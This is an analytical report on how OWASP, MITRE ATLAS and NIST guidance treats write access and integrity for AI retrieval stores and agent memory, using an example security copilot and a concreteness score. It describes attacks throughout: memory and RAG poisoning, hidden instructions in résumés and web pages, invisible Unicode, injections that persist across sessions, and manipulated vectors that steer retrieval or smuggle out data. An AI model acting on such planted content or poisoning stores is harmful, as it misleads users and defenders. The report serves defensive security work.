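# How OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST guidance treats write access and integrity for AI retrieval stores and agent memory

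## What has to be protected, and how to tell whether advice is concrete

A language model by itself answers from what it learned in training, but many AI assistants also use text kept outside the model, in retrieval stores and agent memory. A retrieval store is a collection of indexed documents, often in a vector database. When a question arrives, the system searches the store and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Agent memory is information that an AI agent (a model that uses tools and acts over many steps) saves and reads back in later sessions, such as a user's preferences or a conclusion from earlier work.

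Anyone who can write to a retrieval store or an agent's memory can steer the assistant without touching the model or typing a prompt. Poisoning means placing false or malicious content in a store so that the system later retrieves it and acts on it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 studies in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Of 64 papers on attacks, 42 describe attacks that start by poisoning stored content before any search takes place, while only 4 of 56 papers on defences describe defences that start by protecting that content.

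Three bodies offer guidance to security teams. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes community-written security guides. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency. Readers need to know how text gets into these stores before they can judge the advice about writing to them.

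### How a document becomes a retrievable entry

Suppose a company has a wiki page that explains how it handles alerts from its build servers. An ingestion service, a program that adds content to the store, collects the page and converts it to clean text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping headings, timestamps and authorship as metadata at this step. Timestamps and authorship help establish provenance, the record of where an entry came from, who or what wrote it, and how it has changed. If the service discards them, later steps have little to check.

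The service then splits the text into chunks at sentence or section boundaries, with small overlaps to preserve context. One page may produce a dozen entries. The wiki's edit permissions do not apply to these entries in the index unless someone builds that in.

Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. This is slow on small machines. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) reports that embedding 950 passages took about 29 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Publishers of document packs for such devices therefore commonly ship ready-made vectors with the text.

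The write itself happens during indexing, when the service stores the vector, the text and the metadata together. Many systems also keep a keyword index, because keyword search finds exact strings, such as host names, that a search by meaning can miss.

At retrieval time the system embeds the user's question with the same model and compares it with the stored vectors. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a chunk's vector *v*:

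cos(*q*, *v*) = (*q* · *v*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The few chunks with the highest scores go into the model's input. In a vector search, a chunk's vector determines whether its text reaches the model. An attacker who controls the vectors can therefore change which chunks the search retrieves while leaving harmless text in place.

### How an agent saves and recalls a memory

Agent memory often has simpler storage, but the decision to write to it is harder to identify. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) describes a memory system as a persistent store, a write function that turns the agent's current context into an update, and a retrieval function that picks stored entries for a later query. The context is everything the model is given at that moment, including web pages, emails and tool output as well as the user's words.

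Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways an agent's memory gets written. In the first, someone or something instructs the agent to remember a statement, and the agent stores it as given. In the second, the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, contains a policy such as "save relevant information", and the model judges what qualifies. The third is compaction, in which the agent summarises the history when a session ends or the context fills up, and saves the summary. In the fourth, an agent that has completed a task may write up its steps as a reusable skill. They class only the first as a direct write and the other three as inferred writes, because in those the model's reasoning determines what goes into the store.

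In a later session, the retrieval function selects entries that seem relevant and adds them back to the context, where the agent treats them as prior knowledge. Dash and colleagues found that agent systems typically have no validation step between the model deciding to write an entry and the system storing it, and that retrieval does not verify where an entry came from. This may be partly because of how researchers have framed the task. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that they study memory writing as a matter of extracting and organising content, and much less as the point at which authority and provenance should be attached to a record.

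### A security copilot with three stores

A security copilot is an AI assistant that helps security analysts investigate alerts and respond to incidents. Suppose a company runs one that reads from three stores.

| Store | Contents | Usual writer | What a false entry could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reference index | Wiki pages, closed tickets, a threat feed (a supplier's running list of malicious addresses and files) | An ingestion service, copying from sources that many people edit | The copilot misjudges an address or repeats a wrong fact |
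| B: agent memory | The copilot's conclusions, such as "alerts from this host are benign" | The copilot itself | The copilot dismisses real alerts, session after session |
| C: runbooks | Response procedures that analysts have approved | A few senior analysts | The copilot recommends a harmful step with the authority of an approved procedure |

The company is invented, but commercial products hold much the same material. Microsoft's *Describe knowledge base connections* lists wikis, investigation and response procedures, and historical data among the sources customers can connect to Security Copilot by uploading files or linking a search index. A customer who loads wiki pages and approved procedures into one index, under one set of permissions, has merged stores A and C, and the permissions no longer separate who can write to each.

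The Security Alert Triage Agent, which sorts alerts in Microsoft Defender, has a store much like Store B. An analyst who disagrees with its verdict on a reported email can change the verdict and explain why. According to Microsoft's documentation, the explanation stays in an audit record unless the analyst chooses to use it to teach the agent. In that case, the agent turns the explanation into a "lesson", shows a preview, and runs basic checks for relevance and for conflict with earlier feedback. Once the analyst saves the lesson, the agent uses it as evidence in later verdicts on similar emails.

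Anyone with at least the agent's own permissions can teach it. For email alerts, those are read rights and the right to manage alerts. Rejecting feedback requires the Security Administrator role. The permission list has no separate right to write to the agent's memory, so a company that grants alert-management rights is also deciding, perhaps without noticing, who can influence future verdicts.

### Four write paths

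A write path is any route for adding, changing or deleting content in a store. Deleting the entry that records a host as compromised can mislead the copilot as badly as adding one that records the host as clean.

The simplest route is a direct write to the database. Any account or API key (a secret string that identifies a program) with insert, update or delete rights allows this, including forgotten ones. Direct writes bypass the splitting and embedding steps, so the writer can choose an entry's text and its vector separately.

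Automatic ingestion is easier to overlook. In its documentation for Bedrock knowledge bases, Amazon Web Services (AWS) tells customers to sync the index after a data source changes, which copies the changes into the index. Anyone who can edit the source can therefore write to the index, with a delay. For the reference index (A), the actual writers include every employee with a wiki login, the threat feed's supplier, and any outsider whose email becomes a ticket. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in its 2025 risk list, gives the example of a job applicant who hides instructions in a résumé as white text on a white background. The screening system indexes the résumé and later follows the instructions.

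The agent's own writes are a third path, and they come from a legitimate account. Microsoft (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions, with no visible effect. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant updates its memory with the attacker's text. A log would record that write as a normal operation by the assistant.

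Last, someone can change the configuration that names the sources. Microsoft's plugin for Azure AI Search, one of the two ways to connect a knowledge base to Security Copilot, has settings for the API key and for the index fields that hold the vectors, searchable text and titles. A person who can edit such settings can make the copilot read different content without changing any entry in the original index. Owners can also restrict a plugin to owners only, which limits who can use the source, but a reviewer still has to find out who can edit the connection.

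### Three questions that guidance often merges

Advice about "integrity" or "trusted data" can refer to who may write to the store, whether anyone altered an entry after it was written, or whether the entry's content is true. A control that settles one of these questions may do nothing to settle the others.

The question of who may write is one of authorisation. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, state it as a condition on every entry *m* in memory:

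src(*m*) ≠ ⊥ and auth_W(src(*m*), *m*, t_w(*m*)) = 1

Here src(*m*) is the entry's source, ⊥ stands for a missing source, and t_w(*m*) is the time of the write. The condition holds if the system has authenticated the source, tied it to this write, and found that the policy in force at the time allowed the write. A flag that the writer sets to mark itself as approved does not satisfy the condition.

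Integrity in the narrow sense means that an entry has not been altered since it was written. The standard tools for checking this are a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes when any byte of the entry changes, and a digital signature, which ties the fingerprint to the holder of a key. If the hash is stored in the same database as the entry, anyone who can rewrite the entry can probably rewrite the hash too.

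Neither write permissions nor hashes show whether an entry is true. Suppose an attacker who controls a build server gets a comment into a ticket calling the server's alerts a known false positive. The copilot reads the ticket and saves "alerts from this host are benign" to its memory (B). The copilot had permission to write the entry and the hash still matches, but the entry is false. Conversely, a junior analyst who corrects an outdated runbook (C) without approval breaks the write rule, even though the new entry is true.

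The answers can diverge without an attacker. Lin and colleagues point out that an authorised summariser can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. In an experiment they cite, stored notes sometimes expressed a claim with more confidence than the user had, and editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis add a case that doesn't fit neatly under any of the three questions. A publisher with the authority to do so signs a pack of documents and vectors. The text is accurate and nothing has changed since the signing, but the vectors do not encode the text, because an insider chose them to steer the search. The signature shows who published the pack but doesn't show whether the vectors match the text. For a retrieval store, then, "the entry is intact" has to cover the text, the vector and the match between them. They also note that OWASP recommends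 auditing the integrity of the knowledge base but doesn't prescribe how to bind vectors to their text.

That OWASP entry also illustrates the merging. Under a single heading on data validation and source authentication, OWASP recommends validation pipelines, regular integrity audits for "hidden codes and data poisoning", and accepting data only from trusted and verified sources. The last item concerns who may write. The audits are described as integrity audits, but hidden codes and poisoning are defects of content that may have been there since the first write. A team could follow all three recommendations and still be unable to tell whether someone had changed an entry after it was written.

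Microsoft's description of memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot separates the controls more clearly. Classifiers inspect content for malicious instructions and strip them before storage, a separate check compares each explicit memory write with what the user intended, and an audit log records updates. A plain false statement is still hard to catch because it contains no instruction for a classifier to find.

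### The concreteness test

Advice can be sound and still leave an engineer with nothing specific to do. In *Security Best Practices*, Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot (2022) examined 1,013 pieces of security advice for internet-connected devices. They distinguished outcomes, which are goals such as "strong security", from practices, which are specific means that the intended reader can carry out without guesswork. By their definition, 68% of the items were not actionable practices. They also found that only one of the UK government's 13 headline guidelines for such devices qualified, the ban on default passwords.

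The concreteness test applies the same idea to write access and integrity. It consists of five questions about a recommendation, with one point for each yes:

1. Does it name the store?
2. Does it name the writer, meaning the person, service or agent that the rule allows or blocks?
3. Does it name the operation, such as insert, update or delete?
4. Does it name the mechanism, such as a permission, a signature or an approval step?
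5. Does it include a check that can pass or fail?

Advice earns separate points for naming a mechanism and for being checkable because Barrera and colleagues show that either can occur without the other. "Remove the previous owner's personal information" doesn't specify a method, but an inspector can verify the result by examining the device's storage. A rule about the length of a salt (random characters added to a password before hashing) is quite specific, but someone who sees only the final hash can't tell whether the developer followed it.

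Two invented recommendations mark out the range. In the second, a collection is a named group of entries in a vector database.

| Question | "Secure the knowledge base" | "Only the ingestion service account may insert into this collection; confirm by attempting an insert from an analyst account" |
|---|---|---|
| Store | 1 (loosely) | 1 |
| Writer | 0 | 1 |
| Operation | 0 | 1 |
| Mechanism | 0 | 1 |
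| Check | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 5 |

The mechanism point is the hardest to judge for the longer recommendation, which reserves a permission to one account but doesn't name the database setting that enforces this. Barrera and colleagues accept high-level steps when the intended reader knows how to carry them out, as a database engineer would here.

A control can score full marks and still be ineffective. The five-point rule covers only inserts, so an analyst account might still be able to overwrite or delete. The check tries only one account and would also "pass" if the database were down, so a careful tester would also confirm that the ingestion service can still write. Most importantly, the rule doesn't stop the ingestion service from inserting a poisoned wiki page. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured the failure of another concrete check, which recomputes each vector and accepts the stored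 one if the two are close enough. When the tolerance was set from the differences between 8-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, 98–100% of the queries they analysed could still be hijacked. The scoring is also crude because it gives every question equal weight, although failing to name the writer will often matter more than naming the store loosely.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) rated 16 security frameworks against 193 threats on a three-point scale. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative ranked highest, with 65.3% coverage. Coverage measures whether a framework addresses a threat, not how concrete its advice is, so a framework could address every threat on the list in sentences that would each earn one point on this report's scale.

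The meaning of a low score also depends on the type of document, since a risk list is not written as a specification. The *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which OWASP (2026) updated in August, is a ranked list of risks with explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations for a broad readership. OWASP's verification standards are closer to specifications, with requirements that a tester can mark as met or unmet. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is an attack knowledge base that sorts what attackers do into tactics (their goals) and techniques (their means), and labels techniques by maturity, for instance as feasible, demonstrated or realised. NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, and a general control catalogue, SP 800-53, in which many controls contain blanks, called organisation-defined parameters, that each organisation must fill in.

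## Finding write controls in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

The label "LLM08" refers to different risks in different editions of the OWASP list. OWASP (2024) released the 2025 edition in November 2024, with Vector and Embedding Weaknesses as LLM08. That entry comes closest to covering who may write to a retrieval store. In the 2026 edition, dated 3 August 2026, the same entry is LLM09, and LLM08 is Hidden Context Exposure. A policy or audit finding that cites an entry number therefore also needs the edition year.

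Accounts of the 2026 vector entry differ on whether its scope changed. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by an application security company, lists the scope as unchanged. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), from a company that sells security tests for AI agents, describes the entry as covering agent memory held in vector databases, semantic caches and deduplication pipelines as well as RAG. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training site, gives the same list. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, which the outlet produced in partnership with OWASP, also mentions AI memory.

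The 2025 text discusses only RAG, not agent memory. "Unchanged" may fairly describe the type of weakness, but the 2026 entry covers more stores, each with its own write path. A semantic cache reuses earlier answers for questions with similar meanings, so one bad answer can reach many users. A deduplication pipeline discards entries that closely resemble existing ones, so an attacker who adds a false entry first might cause it to discard the correct one.

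ReversingLabs, a software supply chain security company, reports a different expansion, which covers terminal escape sequences and programs that fetch links automatically. Invicti and HackerDNA both place those under Improper Output Handling, so the ReversingLabs account looks like a mix-up.

Respan and HackerDNA describe the 2026 risks at some length but cover the mitigations much less. Scores for the 2025 wording therefore can't be assumed to apply to the 2026 edition, and a team that cites that edition should score OWASP's new wording itself.

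### What the 2025 mitigations govern

Under "Permission and access control", OWASP recommends fine-grained controls, "permission-aware" stores and strict partitions between groups of users. "Access" could include writing, but the related risk is data leakage, and in the matching scenario one group's embeddings appear in answers to another group. Partitions can also limit poisoning if the database enforces them on writes. In the example security copilot, a separate partition for runbooks (C) could stop someone who can write to the reference index (A) from adding a false procedure. If a team sets up partitions only to prevent leaks, every analyst might still be able to edit the runbooks.

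The main write rule appears under "Data validation & source authentication", where OWASP recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources. OWASP doesn't explain who decides that a source is trusted or what verification involves. A company's own wiki would probably count as trusted because the company runs it, but verifying the server's identity doesn't check the changes made by the many employees who can edit its pages.

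The same mitigation includes regular audits of the knowledge base's integrity, but *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) reports that the major vector-store products have no native controls for checking embedding integrity, spotting unusual vectors at ingestion or proving provenance cryptographically. Wanger showed that an attacker with write access to the ingestion pipeline can hide stolen data in the vectors by adding noise to them, rotating them or scaling them, which an audit of the text alone would miss.

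"Data review for combination & classification" partly covers writes. OWASP recommends a thorough review when a team combines data from different sources, and tags that control access levels. The tags mainly control who can read the data. The review is well timed because most of the reference index's content comes from combining sources, but OWASP doesn't say who should do the review or make the write depend on its result.

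Under "Monitoring and Logging", OWASP recommends detailed immutable logs of retrieval activities. If investigators find a false entry in the copilot's memory (B) after a poisoning, they can use such a log to identify which later investigations retrieved it. The log doesn't record which account wrote the entry, or when.

The concreteness test gives these results when the score counts only what each mitigation contributes to controlling writes or keeping entries intact:

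| 2025 mitigation | Mainly governs | Store | Writer | Operation | Mechanism | Check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission and access control | Reading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Data validation and source authentication | Writing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Data review for combination and classification | Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Monitoring and logging | Reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

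Some of these scores are arguable. "Trusted and verified sources" describes a class of writer, but it gets no point because it doesn't specify who belongs to that class. Validation gets the mechanism point because OWASP's scenario requires it before data enters the knowledge base, whereas nothing is conditional on the review of combined data. Logging scores zero here but would score higher on a test of retrieval controls, since an immutable log is a specific mechanism that a tester could try to alter.

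No mitigation earns the point for specifying who may write or the point for giving a way to check the control. The two gaps are connected because, until someone decides which accounts may write, a tester who inserts an entry can't tell whether the control has failed.

Cyber Security News summarises the 2026 advice as recommending authorisation before retrieval, with access checks "prior to embedding generation". This wording is no clearer. Embedding happens both at indexing and at query time, so the phrase could describe a write control or a read control.

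### What the résumé fix would catch

OWASP's proposed fix for the résumé with white-on-white instructions is to use text extraction tools that "ignore formatting and detect hidden content" and to validate every document before adding it to the knowledge base.

Ignoring formatting partly conflicts with detecting hidden content. An extractor that ignores formatting turns the white text into ordinary text that a reviewer or classifier can see, but it also discards the evidence that the text was white. If nothing examines the output, the instructions go straight into the index, which is how the attack worked originally. To detect that text was hidden, a tool has to compare the file's contents with what a person would see. It could inspect colours and font sizes before discarding them, or render the page as an image and run character recognition on it.

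A comparison like this should catch tricks that attackers already use. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* cites ten injection payloads that Forcepoint X-Labs, a security research team, found in the wild in April 2026. They included web page text hidden from human readers by styling rules and white-on-white layers in PDF files. HackerDNA describes another trick, writing instructions in invisible Unicode characters. Catching it requires a filter on the characters themselves, because a check on colour alone would miss them.

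The fix does much less against visible text, such as a false qualification in ordinary black type or the false ticket comment about the build server's alerts. Respan notes that many attacks in the 2026 vector category succeed without any instructions in the retrieved content. Validation at ingestion also doesn't stop someone from writing directly to the database.

Accepting data only from trusted sources is also difficult in this scenario because a recruitment system exists to take documents from strangers. It can verify that an applicant controls an email address, but it can't restrict itself to applicants it already trusts. The copilot has the same problem with tickets that begin as emails from outside the company. A workable rule would have to admit such material, label its origin and limit what the assistant may conclude from it, but the 2025 entry contains no such rule.

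### Write problems in the other entries

Data and Model Poisoning is LLM04 in the 2025 edition and LLM05 in 2026. The 2025 summary already includes manipulating embedding data. Respan describes the 2026 entry as covering poisoning wherever a system ingests, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, including when it creates embeddings or retrieves passages. HackerDNA also includes pipelines that keep learning from new content without validating it. This entry applies to a false wiki page being added to the reference index.

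HackerDNA says that teams cannot patch poisoning and must instead revalidate data, retrain the model or replace it. This advice fits trained models better than retrieval stores, where an administrator can delete the bad entry if someone can find it. Finding what the assistant derived from that entry is harder. If the copilot read a false ticket and saved its own conclusion, deleting the ticket leaves the conclusion in memory. Recovery then depends on provenance that links the conclusion to the ticket.

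Prompt Injection (LLM01) now explicitly covers persistence. Invicti and Respan both explain that an injection that reaches long-term memory or a RAG corpus affects every later session that reads from it. OWASP's main remedy is to limit the damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP advises assuming attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and restricting what the model can do and what its outputs can reach. Those outputs can reach a memory store, so the advice implies a limit on memory writes but doesn't state one.

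The most concrete material on write permissions is in Excessive Agency (LLM03), an entry that isn't about retrieval stores. One of its examples, in Respan's paraphrase, is a read-only integration that connects with an identity that also has UPDATE and DELETE rights. The example includes a writer, two operations and a mechanism, and a tester can check it by listing the account's privileges. It would score four of the five points, missing only the store. For the copilot, this means the account that searches the runbooks should not have permission to change them. This control doesn't help with the wiki, where employees can do harm using their normal editing rights.

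Supply Chain (LLM04) contains the list's clearest advice on integrity protection. Respan reports that the 2026 version favours integrity checks, signing and file hashes over model documentation, which describes provenance but doesn't guarantee it. The entry mainly concerns models, adapters and training data, but a company that downloads ready-made document packs could apply the same measures to them.

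Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08) concerns leaks rather than writes, although its scope includes policy text that the system retrieves from a knowledge base. SecureFlag's training page *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* lists preventions such as keeping credentials out of prompts, minimising tool descriptions and limiting request rates. These are meant to stop leaks or make them harmless, and none restricts writing to a store. However, a leak can make a malicious write easier to request, because an attacker who extracts the tool definitions may learn the name and parameters of the function that saves memories. SecureFlag's advice to enforce authorisation outside the model also applies to memory, because a system prompt instruction such as "save only confirmed conclusions" is not an access control.

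For the copilot, the problems and entries match up roughly as follows:

| Problem | Where to look in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| A document or saved memory contains instructions to the model | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| The copilot's account can change a store that it only needs to read | LLM03 Excessive Agency |
| A supplier's document pack has been replaced or altered | LLM04 Supply Chain |
| False content enters the index through ingestion | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning |
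| The copilot saves a wrong conclusion with no attacker involved | LLM07 Misinformation |
| An attacker uses leaked tool definitions to plan a write | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure |
| One group can reach another's entries, or manipulated vectors steer the search | LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |

Agent memory falls on the boundary between two OWASP lists. OWASP now applies the LLM Top 10 to models used as components inside an application, and a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications to models that act, with tools and memory between sessions. The second list has its own entry on poisoned memory, ASI06. The copilot belongs under both because it searches documents like a component and saves conclusions like an agent. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from Mend.io, another application security company, suggests choosing the list by capability, asking of every AI component whether it can call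 tools, whether it keeps state between sessions, and what it can write to and what depends on that. The question about writing addresses write access more directly than anything in the 2025 vector entry.

### What the ranking shows about write attacks

The vector entry fell from eighth to ninth, but the ranking method makes it hard to conclude that attacks on stores matter less than they did. Earlier editions relied on a vote of practitioners. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and used classifiers to sort the 6,639 (86%) that had enough detail. The vote counts for 75% of the ranking and the incident data for 25%. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders kept the vote dominant so that one noisy year of data could not override practitioners' judgement.

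Invicti, Respan and ReversingLabs report how practitioner votes compared with incident counts for several entries. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but incident counts alone would have dropped it from the top ten. Misinformation had the widest gap on the list, ranking near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. The vote and the incident record agreed on excessive agency. None of the three accounts gives separate vote and incident rankings for the vector entry.

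Prompt injection stayed first despite its thin incident record, so the vote largely determines where an entry lands. This allows only a rough inference, but ninth place probably means that practitioners ranked vector weaknesses low and that the incident data differed less from their ranking than it did for misinformation. OWASP's September announcement (OWASP, 2026) quotes Steve Wilson, the list's founder, describing the exercise as a test of community expertise against real incidents, but the published accounts don't give the result of that test for vector weaknesses.

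Separate positions in the Top 10 wouldn't measure write attacks anyway, because a poisoned document could count as prompt injection, data poisoning or a vector weakness, depending on which feature is used to classify it. The vector category also includes attacks that only read data, such as reconstructing text from embeddings.

The choice of databases also matters because vulnerability databases record flaws in products, such as the authentication flaws OWASP cites in Milvus, a vector database, and RAGFlow, a RAG platform. HackerDNA rates the severity of both flaws at 9.3 out of 10. A false wiki page in one company's private index is not a product flaw, so it would probably never appear in a vulnerability database.

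OWASP says the count for prompt injection is low because teams fight it hard, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That explanation seems less convincing for write attacks, because few published defences start by protecting stored content. A low count could mean that these attacks are rare, or that companies rarely detect them, since a log may record an agent's malicious memory update as routine. The ranking doesn't show which is true, and a security team would learn more from reviewing the write history of its own stores.

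### Whether the list should be more specific

In the list's defence, HackerDNA calls the Top 10 an awareness document, and Infosecurity Magazine says it is meant to help developers and security staff set priorities. A list that covers every kind of LLM application can't name the service account that writes to one company's index. Raising awareness has value in itself, since the 2025 edition was the first with a separate entry for vectors and embeddings. Walsh argues in *OWASP's Updated Top 10 LLM Includes Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* that OWASP's work is badly needed because application security lacks standards and regulation.

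OWASP also directs readers to more detailed material. The 2026 edition has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine external frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A separate crosswalk, in OWASP's *Resources Library*, links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in established frameworks. These mappings help readers find write controls only if the documents they point to cover writes. OWASP also has a verification standard for AI, AISVS.

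This is a reasonable defence of the list's general wording, but OWASP also invites a stricter reading by advertising the 2026 guide as offering "actionable mitigations" to developers and architects. Respan says that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP material as a baseline even though it has no legal force. A supplier could partition its vector database, log every retrieval and tell a buyer in good faith that it had followed OWASP's advice on access control and logging, without restricting any writes.

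The format also leaves room for more detail. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the mitigations for sensitive information disclosure come in tiers, so that teams can adopt them gradually. The 2025 logging advice already specifies which activity to log, but it lists only retrieval. Adding the four words "inserts, updates and deletions" would have alerted readers to the need to log writes too.

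## Finding memory write controls in OWASP's guidance on AI agents

Two OWASP documents deal directly with agent memory. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) is a threat guide first published in February 2025 and updated to version 1.1 that December. It describes 17 threats, starting with Memory Poisoning (T1), and groups its mitigations into "playbooks". The other is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) announced in December 2025. Its sixth entry is Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06).

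A team that wants to control memory writes needs both the threat guide and ASI06, because each includes a control the other lacks. The threat guide recommends cryptographic validation of stored entries, and ASI06 restricts what an agent may save from its own output.

### Which stores the two documents cover

The threat guide defines memory poisoning as exploiting an AI system's short-term memory (the context of the current session) or long-term memory to introduce malicious or false data. The guide also covers memory shared by several users, and vector databases when they hold an agent's long-term memory. In one scenario, which closely matches the example security copilot, an attacker gradually alters a security system's memory until the system classifies malicious activity as normal.

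For retrieval stores, OWASP refers readers back to the vector entry in its 2025 LLM Top 10, which doesn't specify who may write to them. The memory playbook therefore clearly applies to the copilot's saved conclusions (B), but a team would have to decide for itself whether to apply it to the reference index (A) or the runbooks (C).

ASI06 has a wider scope. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the agentic list's co-lead, includes summaries, RAG entries, cached state and outputs that an agent stores for later steps. An October 2025 draft of the entry, *Update ASI06_Memory_and_Context_Poisoning .md*, describes three ways to poison a RAG store. An attacker can plant text in a wiki or email that a pipeline later collects, upload files directly after gaining access to the database, or submit a malicious document through an ordinary upload feature whose users are trusted too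 much. All three copilot stores fall within ASI06's scope.

### What ASI06 adds to the LLM Top 10

One addition is persistence across sessions. The 2025 LLM list has an entry on data poisoning, but OWASP describes that kind as "static" and says memory poisoning goes further by corrupting persistent memory while the agent is running. This difference narrowed in August 2026, when OWASP extended its prompt injection entry to cover injections that reach long-term memory.

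The more lasting addition is that the agent itself can write to memory, while the model in a plain RAG application only reads. Sotiropoulos notes that companies increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of retraining the model, which moves the risks of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) from controlled training pipelines into live systems. Someone can review a dataset before a fine-tuning run, but a memory write may happen mid-conversation with nobody watching.

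### The memory playbook

Playbook 2 in the threat guide covers memory poisoning and "cascading hallucinations", in which an agent's own error enters its memory and later reasoning builds on it. OWASP labels the playbook's three steps proactive, reactive and detective.

Several of OWASP's controls apply before the system commits a write. It recommends scanning candidate entries for anomalies, having other agents or an external system validate any change that will persist across sessions, and "probabilistic truth-checking" of new knowledge against trusted sources. In the copilot, the model's request to save a conclusion would go into a queue. A scanner would look for hidden instructions, a second system would compare the claim with other records, and only then would a memory service write the entry. OWASP doesn't say how probable a claim must be to be accepted, or what should happen when validators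 return different results.

The playbook also limits persistence to trusted sources and requires source attribution for every memory update. Each entry would then carry a field that identifies the ticket, web page or user statement it came from. The memory service should fill in this field, because a model that has read a malicious document could write a false source.

For long-term data, OWASP adds "cryptographic validation". A memory service could sign each entry when writing it and verify the signature before the agent reads the entry. This would reveal changes made directly in the database, if the signing key is kept elsewhere. OWASP doesn't say what to sign or who should hold the key.

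Session isolation is harder to apply to the copilot. Isolation is meant to stop an agent from carrying "unintended knowledge" between user sessions, but the copilot's memory is designed to carry conclusions between sessions. A team would have to define which transfers are intended. For example, the team might let the copilot carry conclusions between sessions in the same investigation, but require approval before they reach another investigation.

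Other controls help detect or undo bad writes. OWASP recommends logging memory access and flagging memory that an agent rewrites unusually often. Such flags suit the guide's travel-booking scenario, in which an attacker repeatedly reinforces a false pricing rule until the agent registers chartered flights as free. For recovery, the playbook includes snapshots, rollback, version control and a record of how knowledge changed over time. Restoring a snapshot also discards every good entry written since, whereas version control can reverse a single change.

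The playbook lists snapshots under its reactive step and version control under its detective step, which could mislead a team about when to start them. Both have to be running before an attack, and a team that waited for an incident would have nothing to restore. OWASP also calls for "AI-generated" snapshots. It would be safer for the database to make them, since an agent with poisoned memory might leave out the entries that investigators need.

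Two relevant passages are outside this playbook. Playbook 3 recommends version control and peer review for "memory definitions", as for code. OWASP doesn't define the term, but it plausibly includes the settings that determine what an agent saves and where, in which case the recommendation would help with the configuration write path. OWASP also says that memory integrity belongs partly to Playbook 5, on human oversight, but none of that playbook's steps mentions memory.

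The table gives the concreteness test results for the controls that affect writing or integrity. A control gets the check point if its wording makes clear what would count as a failure.

| Playbook 2 control | Store | Writer | Operation | Mechanism | Check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan candidate entries for anomalies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Save only from trusted sources | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
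| Validate long-term data cryptographically | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Isolate sessions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Limit retention by sensitivity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Attribute every update to a source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Validate and truth-check before commit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Flag unusually frequent rewrites | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Keep versions and roll back | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

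These scores are higher than the 2025 vector entry's, partly because an auditor can test some of the controls, for example by searching for memory entries without a source or trying to save one that skips validation. None of the controls earns the writer point, because "trusted sources" is no more specific here than in the LLM list.

### The nine ASI06 guidelines

In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida quotes ASI06's nine prevention guidelines and applies each to Biotrackr, a health-data chat agent Velida built as a side project. Biotrackr saves conversations in a database, and when a user reopens one, its full history is loaded back into the agent's context.

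| ASI06 guideline, shortened | Store | Writer | Operation | Mechanism | Check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt data and give least-privilege access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scan all new memory writes before commit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Isolate user sessions and domains | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Allow only authenticated, curated sources; limit retention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
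| Require source attribution; detect suspicious updates | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Keep an agent's own output out of trusted memory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Use snapshots, versions, separate namespaces and trust scores | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Expire unverified memory | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
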